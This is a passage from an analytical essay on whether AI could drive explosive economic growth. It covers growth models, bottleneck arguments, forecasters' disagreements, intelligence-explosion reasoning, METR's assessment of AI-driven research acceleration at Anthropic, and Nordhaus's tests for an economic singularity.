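To judge whether AI could cause another acceleration in growth, we need to know what caused the earlier ones. Many economists start from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A farmer who lends out her plough can't use it that day, but she can teach others her way of rotating crops and keep using it herself. A larger population has more people who might think of something useful, and everyone can benefit from what one of them finds.

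For most of history this produced a loop, described in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, in which more ideas led to more output, then to more people, and then to more ideas. Better farming fed more children, some of whom grew up to improve farming further. The loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Output kept rising but no longer increased the population, which could be why growth stopped speeding up.

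The standard model describes the supply of ideas with one equation:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make the economy, and R is the amount of research. The number λ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and φ shows how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For A to keep growing at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^φ. This gives a simple rule for the long run:

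growth rate of A = (λ/φ) × growth rate of R

In their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the American economy. At that ratio, productivity grows by about 1.3 per cent a year if research effort grows by 4 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of worldwide research effort at under 5 per cent a year. Research effort can't outgrow the population forever, because the share of people doing research can't pass 100 per cent. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth falls to 0.7 per cent a year by 2100. If research effort grew no faster than that, productivity would grow by only about 0.2 per cent a year.

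AI workers could increase the amount of research without population growth. Suppose a country's research suddenly rose a hundredfold and stayed there. If productivity had been growing at 1.3 per cent a year and researchers never duplicated one another's work, then according to the equation the country would be 3.3 times as productive after ten years. That increase would have taken about 92 years at the old rate, so the result is close to the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

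Most of that gain would come unrealistically early, with productivity up by two-thirds in the first year, because the equation leaves out the time that experiments take. By the tenth year, growth would be down to about 3 per cent and still falling as the easier ideas ran out. A single increase in research, however large, gives only a temporary burst of growth, and research has to keep increasing for growth to keep speeding up.

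### Closing the loop with machines

Extra output could pay for that rise if machines did the research. A country that gets richer doesn't automatically get more scientists, but it can buy more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out when this would make growth accelerate. They assume that AI and robots can do every job, so that output depends on ideas and on K, the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers:

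output = A × K^d

If d is 1, doubling the number of machines doubles output. A smaller d means that something else, such as land, is scarce. Suppose output is 1 per cent higher than it would have been, and people still spend the same shares of it on research and machines.

1. Research rises by 1 per cent, which in the long run raises the stock of ideas by λ/φ per cent.
2. The stock of machines also ends up 1 per cent larger, which raises output by d per cent.
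3. Together these raise output by a further λ/φ + d per cent.

Growth accelerates if that further rise is larger than the one that started it, which means that

λ/φ + d > 1

With λ/φ at 0.32, d has to be more than 0.68 for each increase in output to lead to a larger one. If d is 0.9, an extra 1 per cent of output leads to another 1.22 per cent, then 1.49, then 1.82, and the total has no limit. If d is 0.5, the extra 1 per cent leads to another 0.82 per cent, then 0.67, then 0.55, and output ends up about 5.6 per cent higher in total.

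Erdil and Besiroglu think d is probably above 0.68. In principle, a firm that duplicated everything in a factory, including the site, could make twice as much. But nobody can duplicate all the land and minerals on Earth, and we may not be able to tell from measurements of today's economy how scarce those would be in one many times larger.

Accelerating growth can still be slow for a long time. If d is 0.9 and growth starts at 3 per cent a year, each doubling of output makes growth only about 13 per cent faster in this model, even if researchers never duplicate work. Growth would take more than 160 years to reach 30 per cent, or about 125 years if d is 1. Passing the threshold therefore doesn't imply explosive growth within anyone's lifetime, unless automation itself raises growth a lot at the start.

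That push could come from cheap AI workers. In a separate calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that there are no new ideas and that the economy invests its savings in machines and AI workers. If people save a fifth of output and each AI worker costs $15,000, their formula gives growth of 30 per cent a year. If each costs $150,000, it gives 6 per cent. The lower cost is based on an estimate that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the higher one would apply if it takes 10¹⁶. Nobody knows which figure is closer. If chips kept getting cheaper at the rate they were when the paper was written, the higher cost would fall to the lower one in about eight years.

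The calculation makes other optimistic assumptions. It assumes that chips hardly wear out. If they lost 30 per cent of their value a year, people would have to save about twice as much. It also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. If every AI worker needed one that cost another $100,000, roughly the price of an industrial robot in 2015, growth would be about 7 per cent. Many AI workers would never need a body, but an economy that grew by 30 per cent a year would need many new buildings, and constructing them takes physical work.

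Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of transformative AI, reach a similar conclusion from a wider range of models. Automating all production would greatly raise the growth rate even if people still did the research. Automating research would speed up this increase, but might not cause it if people still had to build and run everything the AI researchers designed.

### When some tasks stay slow

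All this assumes that machines can do every job. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018) what happens if people still do a few tasks. Their answer depends on how well more of one thing can make up for less of another. Cheaper food, for example, does little to make up for a shortage of nurses. As machines make some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still expensive, and the pace of progress there limits growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day.

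Amdahl's law describes a similar limit for a single project, but an economy can move its workers. Suppose AI does some tasks in unlimited quantity, and everyone who used to do them moves to the tasks that remain. Erdil and Besiroglu's version of the model then gives

increase in output = (1/f)^(1 + 1/k)

Here f is the share of tasks that only people can do, and k measures how hard it is to substitute one task for another, so a higher k means tighter bottlenecks.

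| Tasks left to people | k = 0.4 | k = 1 | k = 2 | No substitution at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000 times | 400 times | 89 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 3,200 times | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 128 times | 16 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 11 times | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |

Even the right-hand column contains some large numbers. If people still did a tenth of all tasks and nothing could replace their work, output could rise tenfold. That would be growth of 26 per cent a year if it took ten years, or 8 per cent a year if it took thirty. So growth could be very fast for a while despite a bottleneck, though growth from automation alone would stop once everyone was working on the remaining tasks.

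Nobody knows which row or column of the table is right. Studies of how well machines substitute for labour in the American economy imply a k between about 0.14 and 1.2, which is encouraging for people who expect explosive growth. But those studies measured small changes among existing jobs, so they don't show how many cheap films and legal opinions would make up for a shortage of houses. The table also assumes unlimited AI, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, fewer than the American labour force.

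The largest effects of automation would also come last. Take the column where k is 1 and suppose that AI takes over another tenth of all tasks every decade. This adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth in the first decade, nearly 5 in the sixth, when people go from doing half of the tasks to two-fifths, and about 15 in the ninth. Each step removes the same number of tasks, but later steps free more workers for each task that remains. So modest growth while AI does a small part of the work is poor evidence of how fast the economy would grow if AI did nearly all of it.

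*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Keyun Ruan, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Jones that compares a future of explosive growth with one in which bottlenecks limit growth. The two can look alike for decades, because an economy in which AI will eventually do everything and one in which it will get stuck at 75 per cent might grow at the same rate until AI reaches that share.

*From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 opinion piece in the Korea Times by an Oxford researcher, applies the bottleneck argument to the nearer future. Its example is manufacturing, law and banking, which together make up about 20 per cent of the American and British economies. If AI doubled productivity in all three, total output would rise by only 20 per cent. The author expects AI to do little for child care, construction and hospitality, and calls AI enthusiasts' growth forecasts an illusion.

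The calculation is right if people want twice as many of the goods and services these sectors produce. If they instead want everything in the same proportions as before, about 44 per cent of the workers in those sectors would move elsewhere and total output would rise by about 11 per cent. With proportions fixed in this way, even unlimited productivity in a fifth of the economy would raise total output by only 25 per cent.

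But 20 per cent isn't small if it comes quickly. Over ten years it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year, raising American growth from today's 2 per cent to about 3.8 per cent. That is close to the more than 4 per cent that the same piece quotes Elon Musk as predicting for next year, though far below the 10 to 15 per cent it attributes to Amodei. The example also doesn't cover an AGI, which by definition could do the thinking in the other 80 per cent of the economy too. Hospital staff, for instance, spend much of their time on records, scheduling and diagnosis, and only some of their other work has to be done by hand.

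### What the published estimates assume

Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), calculating that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, but that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23 per cent of those within the decade, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments with early language models suggested that firms would save about 14.4 per cent of the cost of each automated task. Multiplying the share of tasks automated by the saving on each gives 0.66 per cent.

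This method works well for a technology that makes existing tasks somewhat cheaper. It leaves out new products, faster science and AI that improves during the decade. Acemoglu knew this and wasn't trying to forecast the effects of AGI, so people who cite his figure as evidence against explosive growth are misusing it.

He now seems to expect AI to do more of the work. The 10 per cent of tasks or jobs he mentioned to the Washington Post in 2026 is about twice the share in his earlier calculation. With the same saving on each task, that share would raise productivity by about 1.4 per cent in ten years, still far from an industrial revolution. This is not his own estimate, and the saving may well be larger with newer models. He signed the July 2026 statement, but he still doubts that the companies are building AI that works reliably, so he has changed his mind less than the signature might suggest.

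At the high end, Hanson calculated in 2001 that growth could rise from 4.3 per cent to about 40 per cent a year once machine intelligence was widely used. In that model, the economy eventually grows about as fast as computing capacity improves. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, relied on the feedback loop between output and ideas. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson gave a 30 per cent chance of growth above 30 per cent a year this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

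Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and they regard any estimate below 20 per cent as unreasonably low. They reviewed nine objections and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. Regulation, physical tasks that take decades to automate, and AI that firms can't trust to follow instructions are among the more serious objections.

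On regulation, they compare AI to the machinery of the industrial revolution. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, but smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament had repealed the laws by the 1840s. On physical limits, they point out that towns and roads cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that the world uses about a thousandth of the energy that reaches it from the Sun. There seems to be room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold, which would take less than eighteen years at 30 per cent a year. But the power stations needed for that growth would still have to be built. China, their best example of fast construction, kept up growth of about 10 per cent for long periods and managed 15 per cent only briefly.

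Nine objections to explosive growth can be strong together even if each is weak. Suppose five of them each have a 20 per cent chance of preventing explosive growth and the other four each have a 5 per cent chance, which fits the ranges Erdil and Besiroglu give. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented it would be only about 27 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at roughly even because they think the objections are correlated, since an AI that was good at solving problems in general would help people get round several bottlenecks at once. That is reasonable, but it makes their estimate depend heavily on how useful a great deal of extra intelligence would be.

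The most dramatic recent result requires much less automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into sectors, because better software can help people design chips and better chips can help them write software. They derive a condition much like Erdil and Besiroglu's, in which progress in each sector helps the others and higher output funds more research in all of them. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and output heads towards infinity within six years.

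Real output would reach some limit first, so the six years are best read as a warning about how soon growth could become very fast. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. That condition matters a lot, because an AI that wrote perfect software but couldn't run a chip factory would soon be limited by the supply of chips. The simulation also starts with software research already fully automated, whereas Claude led about a quarter of such work at Anthropic in August 2026, by the company's own count.

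## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better successor than any person could, and that successor could improve on its own design in turn. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

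Good's argument starts with a machine already well above the human level, so it leaves open whether an AGI could set off an explosion. In an online essay of 1996, *Staring into the Singularity*, the teenage Yudkowsky gave a version that starts at the human level and needs only speed. Computers were then getting twice as fast about every two years. Suppose that AIs as good as human engineers take over the research and run on the computers they design. After two years their computers are twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of research in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The times add up to four years:

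2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Speed can't become infinite, but ten doublings would make the AIs a thousand times faster before the four years ended. Chalmers's "speed explosion" relies on the same loop.

The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which isn't true of computer chips. Bloom and colleagues also studied the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014. A doubling took 18 times as much research at the end of that period as at the start. That works out to an average increase of about 15 per cent with each of some 21 doublings.

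This gives sceptics little support. If each doubling takes 15 per cent more research than the last but the researchers think twice as fast, each doubling still takes only 57 per cent as long as the one before, and the explosion arrives after 4.7 years instead of four. The assumption that research consists only of thinking is much weaker. Chip companies spend a large part of their research money on laboratories and equipment, and a new generation of chips needs factories that take years to build, however fast the designers think.

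### A loop made of software

People who expect an intelligence explosion now mostly expect it to come from software, because a better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as it is finished. Suppose a company with a fixed stock of chips leaves all its research to AIs. If the AIs make their own software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Progress speeds up if the additional AIs more than make up for the next improvement being harder to find.

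Software progress accelerates if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the software's efficiency. Suppose each step is one doubling of efficiency, which also doubles the number of AI researchers. If doubling the research doubles efficiency exactly once, each step needs twice as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. If it doubles efficiency twice, each step needs only 41 per cent more research than the last and takes 71 per cent as long. If it produces only half a doubling, each step needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long.

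The table shows how quickly these cases diverge when the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of total research | Second doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 5 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years |

The number in the first column is the ratio λ/φ from the equation for the supply of ideas. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 0.32 for the whole American economy and about 5 for transistors on a chip, so we have no standard value to borrow for AI software. The ratio for AI software is hard to measure directly because AI companies have increased their staff and their chips at the same time, and either could explain a better model.

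The calculation also tends to overstate the loop's strength, because it assumes that a thousand AIs do a thousand times the work of one, although they may pursue the same ideas. AIs doing research also need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. If the number of AIs doubles while the stock of chips stays the same, each can run only half as many experiments. They could choose better experiments or run smaller ones, but small experiments don't always show what will work in a large model.

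### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how far AI has sped up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training, records of who had contributed what, and internal surveys.

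METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR judged that the company was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

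This result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger thezvi grants that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, the powerful model Anthropic announced in the spring, and a steady pace otherwise. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its document on Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models.

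METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration, and is confident that it was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of them explained why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it stresses how uncertain this estimate is.

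The 80 per cent applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without that help would have been about 1.18. AI therefore made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That is a large effect for any tool, though smaller than the headline figure of two. The estimate leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025, which is already part of the old pace.

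Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

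Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

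Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic about an intelligence explosion who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence. Critics also doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account while depending on the company for access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. However, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published conclusions that were awkward for the company, which is some evidence of METR's independence.

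### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect than METR did. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

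Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be true. If AI made 52 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest alone, the total time would fall to

0.48 + 0.52/12 ≈ 0.52

of what it was, so research as a whole would go about 1.9 times as fast. If AI was responsible for only the 1.6 that METR's guess implies, 41 per cent of the work would be enough. These shares are an illustration, since nobody has measured what part of the work became 12 times faster. Even if AI did that 52 per cent instantly, research would be only 2.1 times as fast as before, so any larger gain has to come from tasks that AI doesn't yet speed up.

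The METR researcher Thomas Kwa has modelled a similar problem, in which AI makes writing code much faster but research also needs other work. A commenter on his model points out that even instant coding would at most double a company's code output if coding used to take half of everyone's time, the other work can't be skipped and nobody writes useless code. People could at best spend all their time on the other work, and so do twice as much of it. If a company produces many times as much code as before, then either much of the extra code is worth little or people have found ways to use code for some of the other work, for example by running many rough experiments instead of one carefully planned one. Kwa presents the model as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

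There is good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and gave little weight to the company's staff survey because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR (2026) published its own survey the same month, in which the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gain in value of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier findings of a gap between how much people think AI helps and how much it does.

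Experiments would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes randomised trials in which programmers did some tasks with AI and others without. Models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, while later ones seem to have sped them up. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggested, because by then some developers were refusing to take part or keeping some of their work out of the study, and it now considers the method unreliable.

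### How firm is the doubling?

METR's figure for the index avoids these problems because benchmark scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two other limitations that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would partly explain why the new pace looks fast. METR adds that its estimate could instead turn out too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

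The 1.9 estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, reports that METR got results between 1.1 and 2.9 with different choices of analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. The scores for Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper and mean that part of the 1.9 is an error. Or Anthropic's models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would mean that 1.4 is too low.

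*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, raised similar doubts when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. The model scored far above the trend, but it may have been unusually large, so the jump might have come from extra computing power and been temporary. Anthropic might also have tuned its models to its internal tests. METR's access helps with the first doubt, since METR saw data on training and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Outsiders can do less about the second, because they can't run the unreleased models on tests Anthropic has never seen.

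I would read all this as fairly strong evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and weaker evidence that it has doubled.

 

The share due to AI is less certain still, because it rests on a judgement whose grounds Anthropic has mostly kept private.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy now sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring what they do in its own research.

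In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same risk report gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

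In the 2 November version of its documents for investors, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the threshold but said that no current model had, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic also admitted there that it had once noticed a large acceleration too late. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as met, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

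The change was partly a precaution, since the policy also applies when Anthropic merely expects such an acceleration. It doesn't mean that an AI can build its own successor. Sceptics suspect that Anthropic, which is about to sell shares, gains from making its technology sound powerful. But false statements to investors carry legal risks, and a warning about losing control of its product might put them off.

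### Can the loop keep itself going?

AI can double the pace of research once without causing an explosion. If new ideas then become harder to find as quickly as AI improves, the pace stays at its new level. If they become harder to find faster than AI improves, the pace falls back. METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving, but an explosion depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next.

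Naam argued in September that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research without people. In a simple model, a loop sustains itself when each gain leads to another of the same size. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, a gain of 100 would lead to a further 10 to 20, then 1 to 4, and the total would come to between 111 and 125. AI would still improve sooner than it would without the loop, but there would be no runaway progress. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

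Naam wrote before METR had published anything about Anthropic's unreleased models. Those models' scores make the feedback loop look stronger than public data did, but they don't refute his argument, because one year of faster progress could be a large first gain followed by small ones.

Patel expects AI research to follow the same course as mathematics, and the comparison is partly sound. AI experiments often produce a numerical score, such as how well a model predicts text, so AIs could try thousands of ideas without waiting for a person to judge them. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, while a test on a large model may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Mathematics is therefore a better guide to how quickly AIs could come up with ideas than to how quickly they could find out which ones work.

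More chips would ease that limit, and better AI helps to pay for them. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in 2026. But part of this apparent acceleration comes from adding two companies together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, so the total grows faster as Anthropic makes up more of it, even if neither company speeds up.

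Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027, and Cotra wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, as Mother Jones reports. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He thinks some people are overreacting, and that those who changed their minds because of METR should have listened to the companies earlier.

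These dates depend heavily on extrapolation. A small difference in how quickly progress accelerates can move the date of full automation by years, and the record since October 2025 is too short to measure the acceleration that precisely.

On 30 November Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account of his essay, reports that Anthropic had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The critic objects that nobody outside the company can confirm either delay. If Anthropic keeps to them, they will postpone the point at which one model starts work on the next. Two weeks is a small part of a development cycle that takes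 months, but it would be a large part of one that took weeks.

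## What observations would settle the dispute?

Anthropic could settle part of the argument about its own progress by publishing the evidence it removed from METR's report. But people also disagree about what public evidence shows. On an Epoch AI podcast about the world in 2040, one speaker said that AI was spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the roadblocks people expect "don't seem to exist in practice". Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) in August that he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed in recent years. Both could be right, since a chatbot can gain hundreds of millions of users without changing call centre employment.

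*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) helps explain why such facts settle so little. People who think superintelligence is near combine claims about the direction of AI, such as that it will take over AI research, with claims about how quickly this will happen and how large the effects will be. The news of 2026 mostly supports the claims about direction, which a sceptic can accept without expecting anything like a second industrial revolution.

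### Why forecasters disagree

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen published estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points. The other two are about 18 points, from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from GATE, a model that Erdil and others built at Epoch. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

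Most of the gap between the forecasts comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's low estimate is based on AI doing 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years, and Korinek and Suh's high estimate on AI doing all of them within twenty. An economist could accept both calculations. The low estimates are also not fully independent. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank adapted Acemoglu's method for their European estimates, and the fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both use his estimate that firms will profitably automate 23 per cent of the tasks AI could affect. If that figure is too low, several forecasts will be too low for the same reason. The highest estimate isn't quite a forecast, because Erdil said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

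The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get the two sides to agree. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 per cent and the median AI expert 25 per cent.

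The participants then read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the experts' median was still 25 per cent, while the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 per cent, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI, but their forecasts still didn't converge. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months studying the other side's arguments, and had to summarise them in a way their opponents accepted.

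The Asterisk essay, by a sceptic who has debated explosive growth for years, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. People start from beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly by evidence unrelated to AI, and a weak argument shouldn't move them far. Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence would have to be:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if explosive growth is coming / chance of it if not)

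A superforecaster who gives explosive growth a 2.5 per cent chance puts the odds at 1 to 39, and an expert who gives it 25 per cent puts them at 1 to 3. To raise the superforecaster to 25 per cent, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Evidence that is only twice as likely would leave them still disagreeing widely, with the superforecaster at 5 per cent and the expert at 40 per cent.

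*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) goes further and describes the main debates about AI's future as subjective disagreements about the history and future of technological change more than objective ones about the technology. That description fits the tournament well. But people with different philosophies of history can still make different predictions about the next five years, and we can check those predictions.

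Many people on both sides predict much the same for the next five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 forecasters with very good records and 401 ordinary Americans between October 2025 and February 2026. Its abstract reports that the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American growth of 2.5 per cent a year, while governments and private forecasters typically predicted 2.0 per cent for the medium run. The newsletter post *AI's phony war?* concludes that the divide mostly vanishes when both sides have to forecast, "except where it matters most". So if growth is 2.5 per cent in 2030, neither side will have much reason to change its mind. They disagree more about the chance of a far larger change, and about what happens after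 2030.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear well before growth explodes. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses "singularity" for a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In the first version of the paper, from 2015, Nordhaus wrote that the key question was how well information can substitute for conventional inputs, such as labour. In a standard model of the economy, the answer determines who gets the income:

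capital's income / labour's income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Effective capital rises when machines become better or more numerous, and σ measures how easily machines can replace workers. As machines improve, capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1, because workers then become the scarce part of production.

Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus set σ at 1.25 and made capital 10 per cent more effective every year. Growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays constant. If capital starts with a third of all income, a tenfold rise in effective capital per worker increases its share to 44 per cent with that σ, but would cut it to 22 per cent with a σ of 0.8.

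Nordhaus compared the model's predictions with American data. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* and the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* describe these four tests:

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | It speeds up | No, it was slowing down |
| Price of investment goods, relative to wages | It falls faster and faster | No |
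| Capital stock, relative to output | It rises rapidly | No |
| Capital's share of national income | It rises towards 100% | It rose modestly |

Hanson counts four of six predictions as failures, while Futurism counts two of seven indicators as successes. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which according to the forum post means not before 2100.

Nordhaus hoped that economists would keep applying his tests as new data came in. Even the 2021 version came out before ChatGPT, so his results don't cover the recent boom in AI. An update would be useful, but some of the tests could miss a sudden change. If effective capital per worker grew by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 24 years to rise tenfold, and capital's share would rise by less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. A larger share wouldn't prove much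 either, since the share of profits in Britain nearly doubled during the industrial revolution without a singularity.

The price test could give the wrong answer. In Nordhaus's model, investment goods become very cheap, but Patel expects chip rents to rise as AI improves. If he is right, chips, an important investment good, could become more expensive just as AGI arrives.

### What each view predicts

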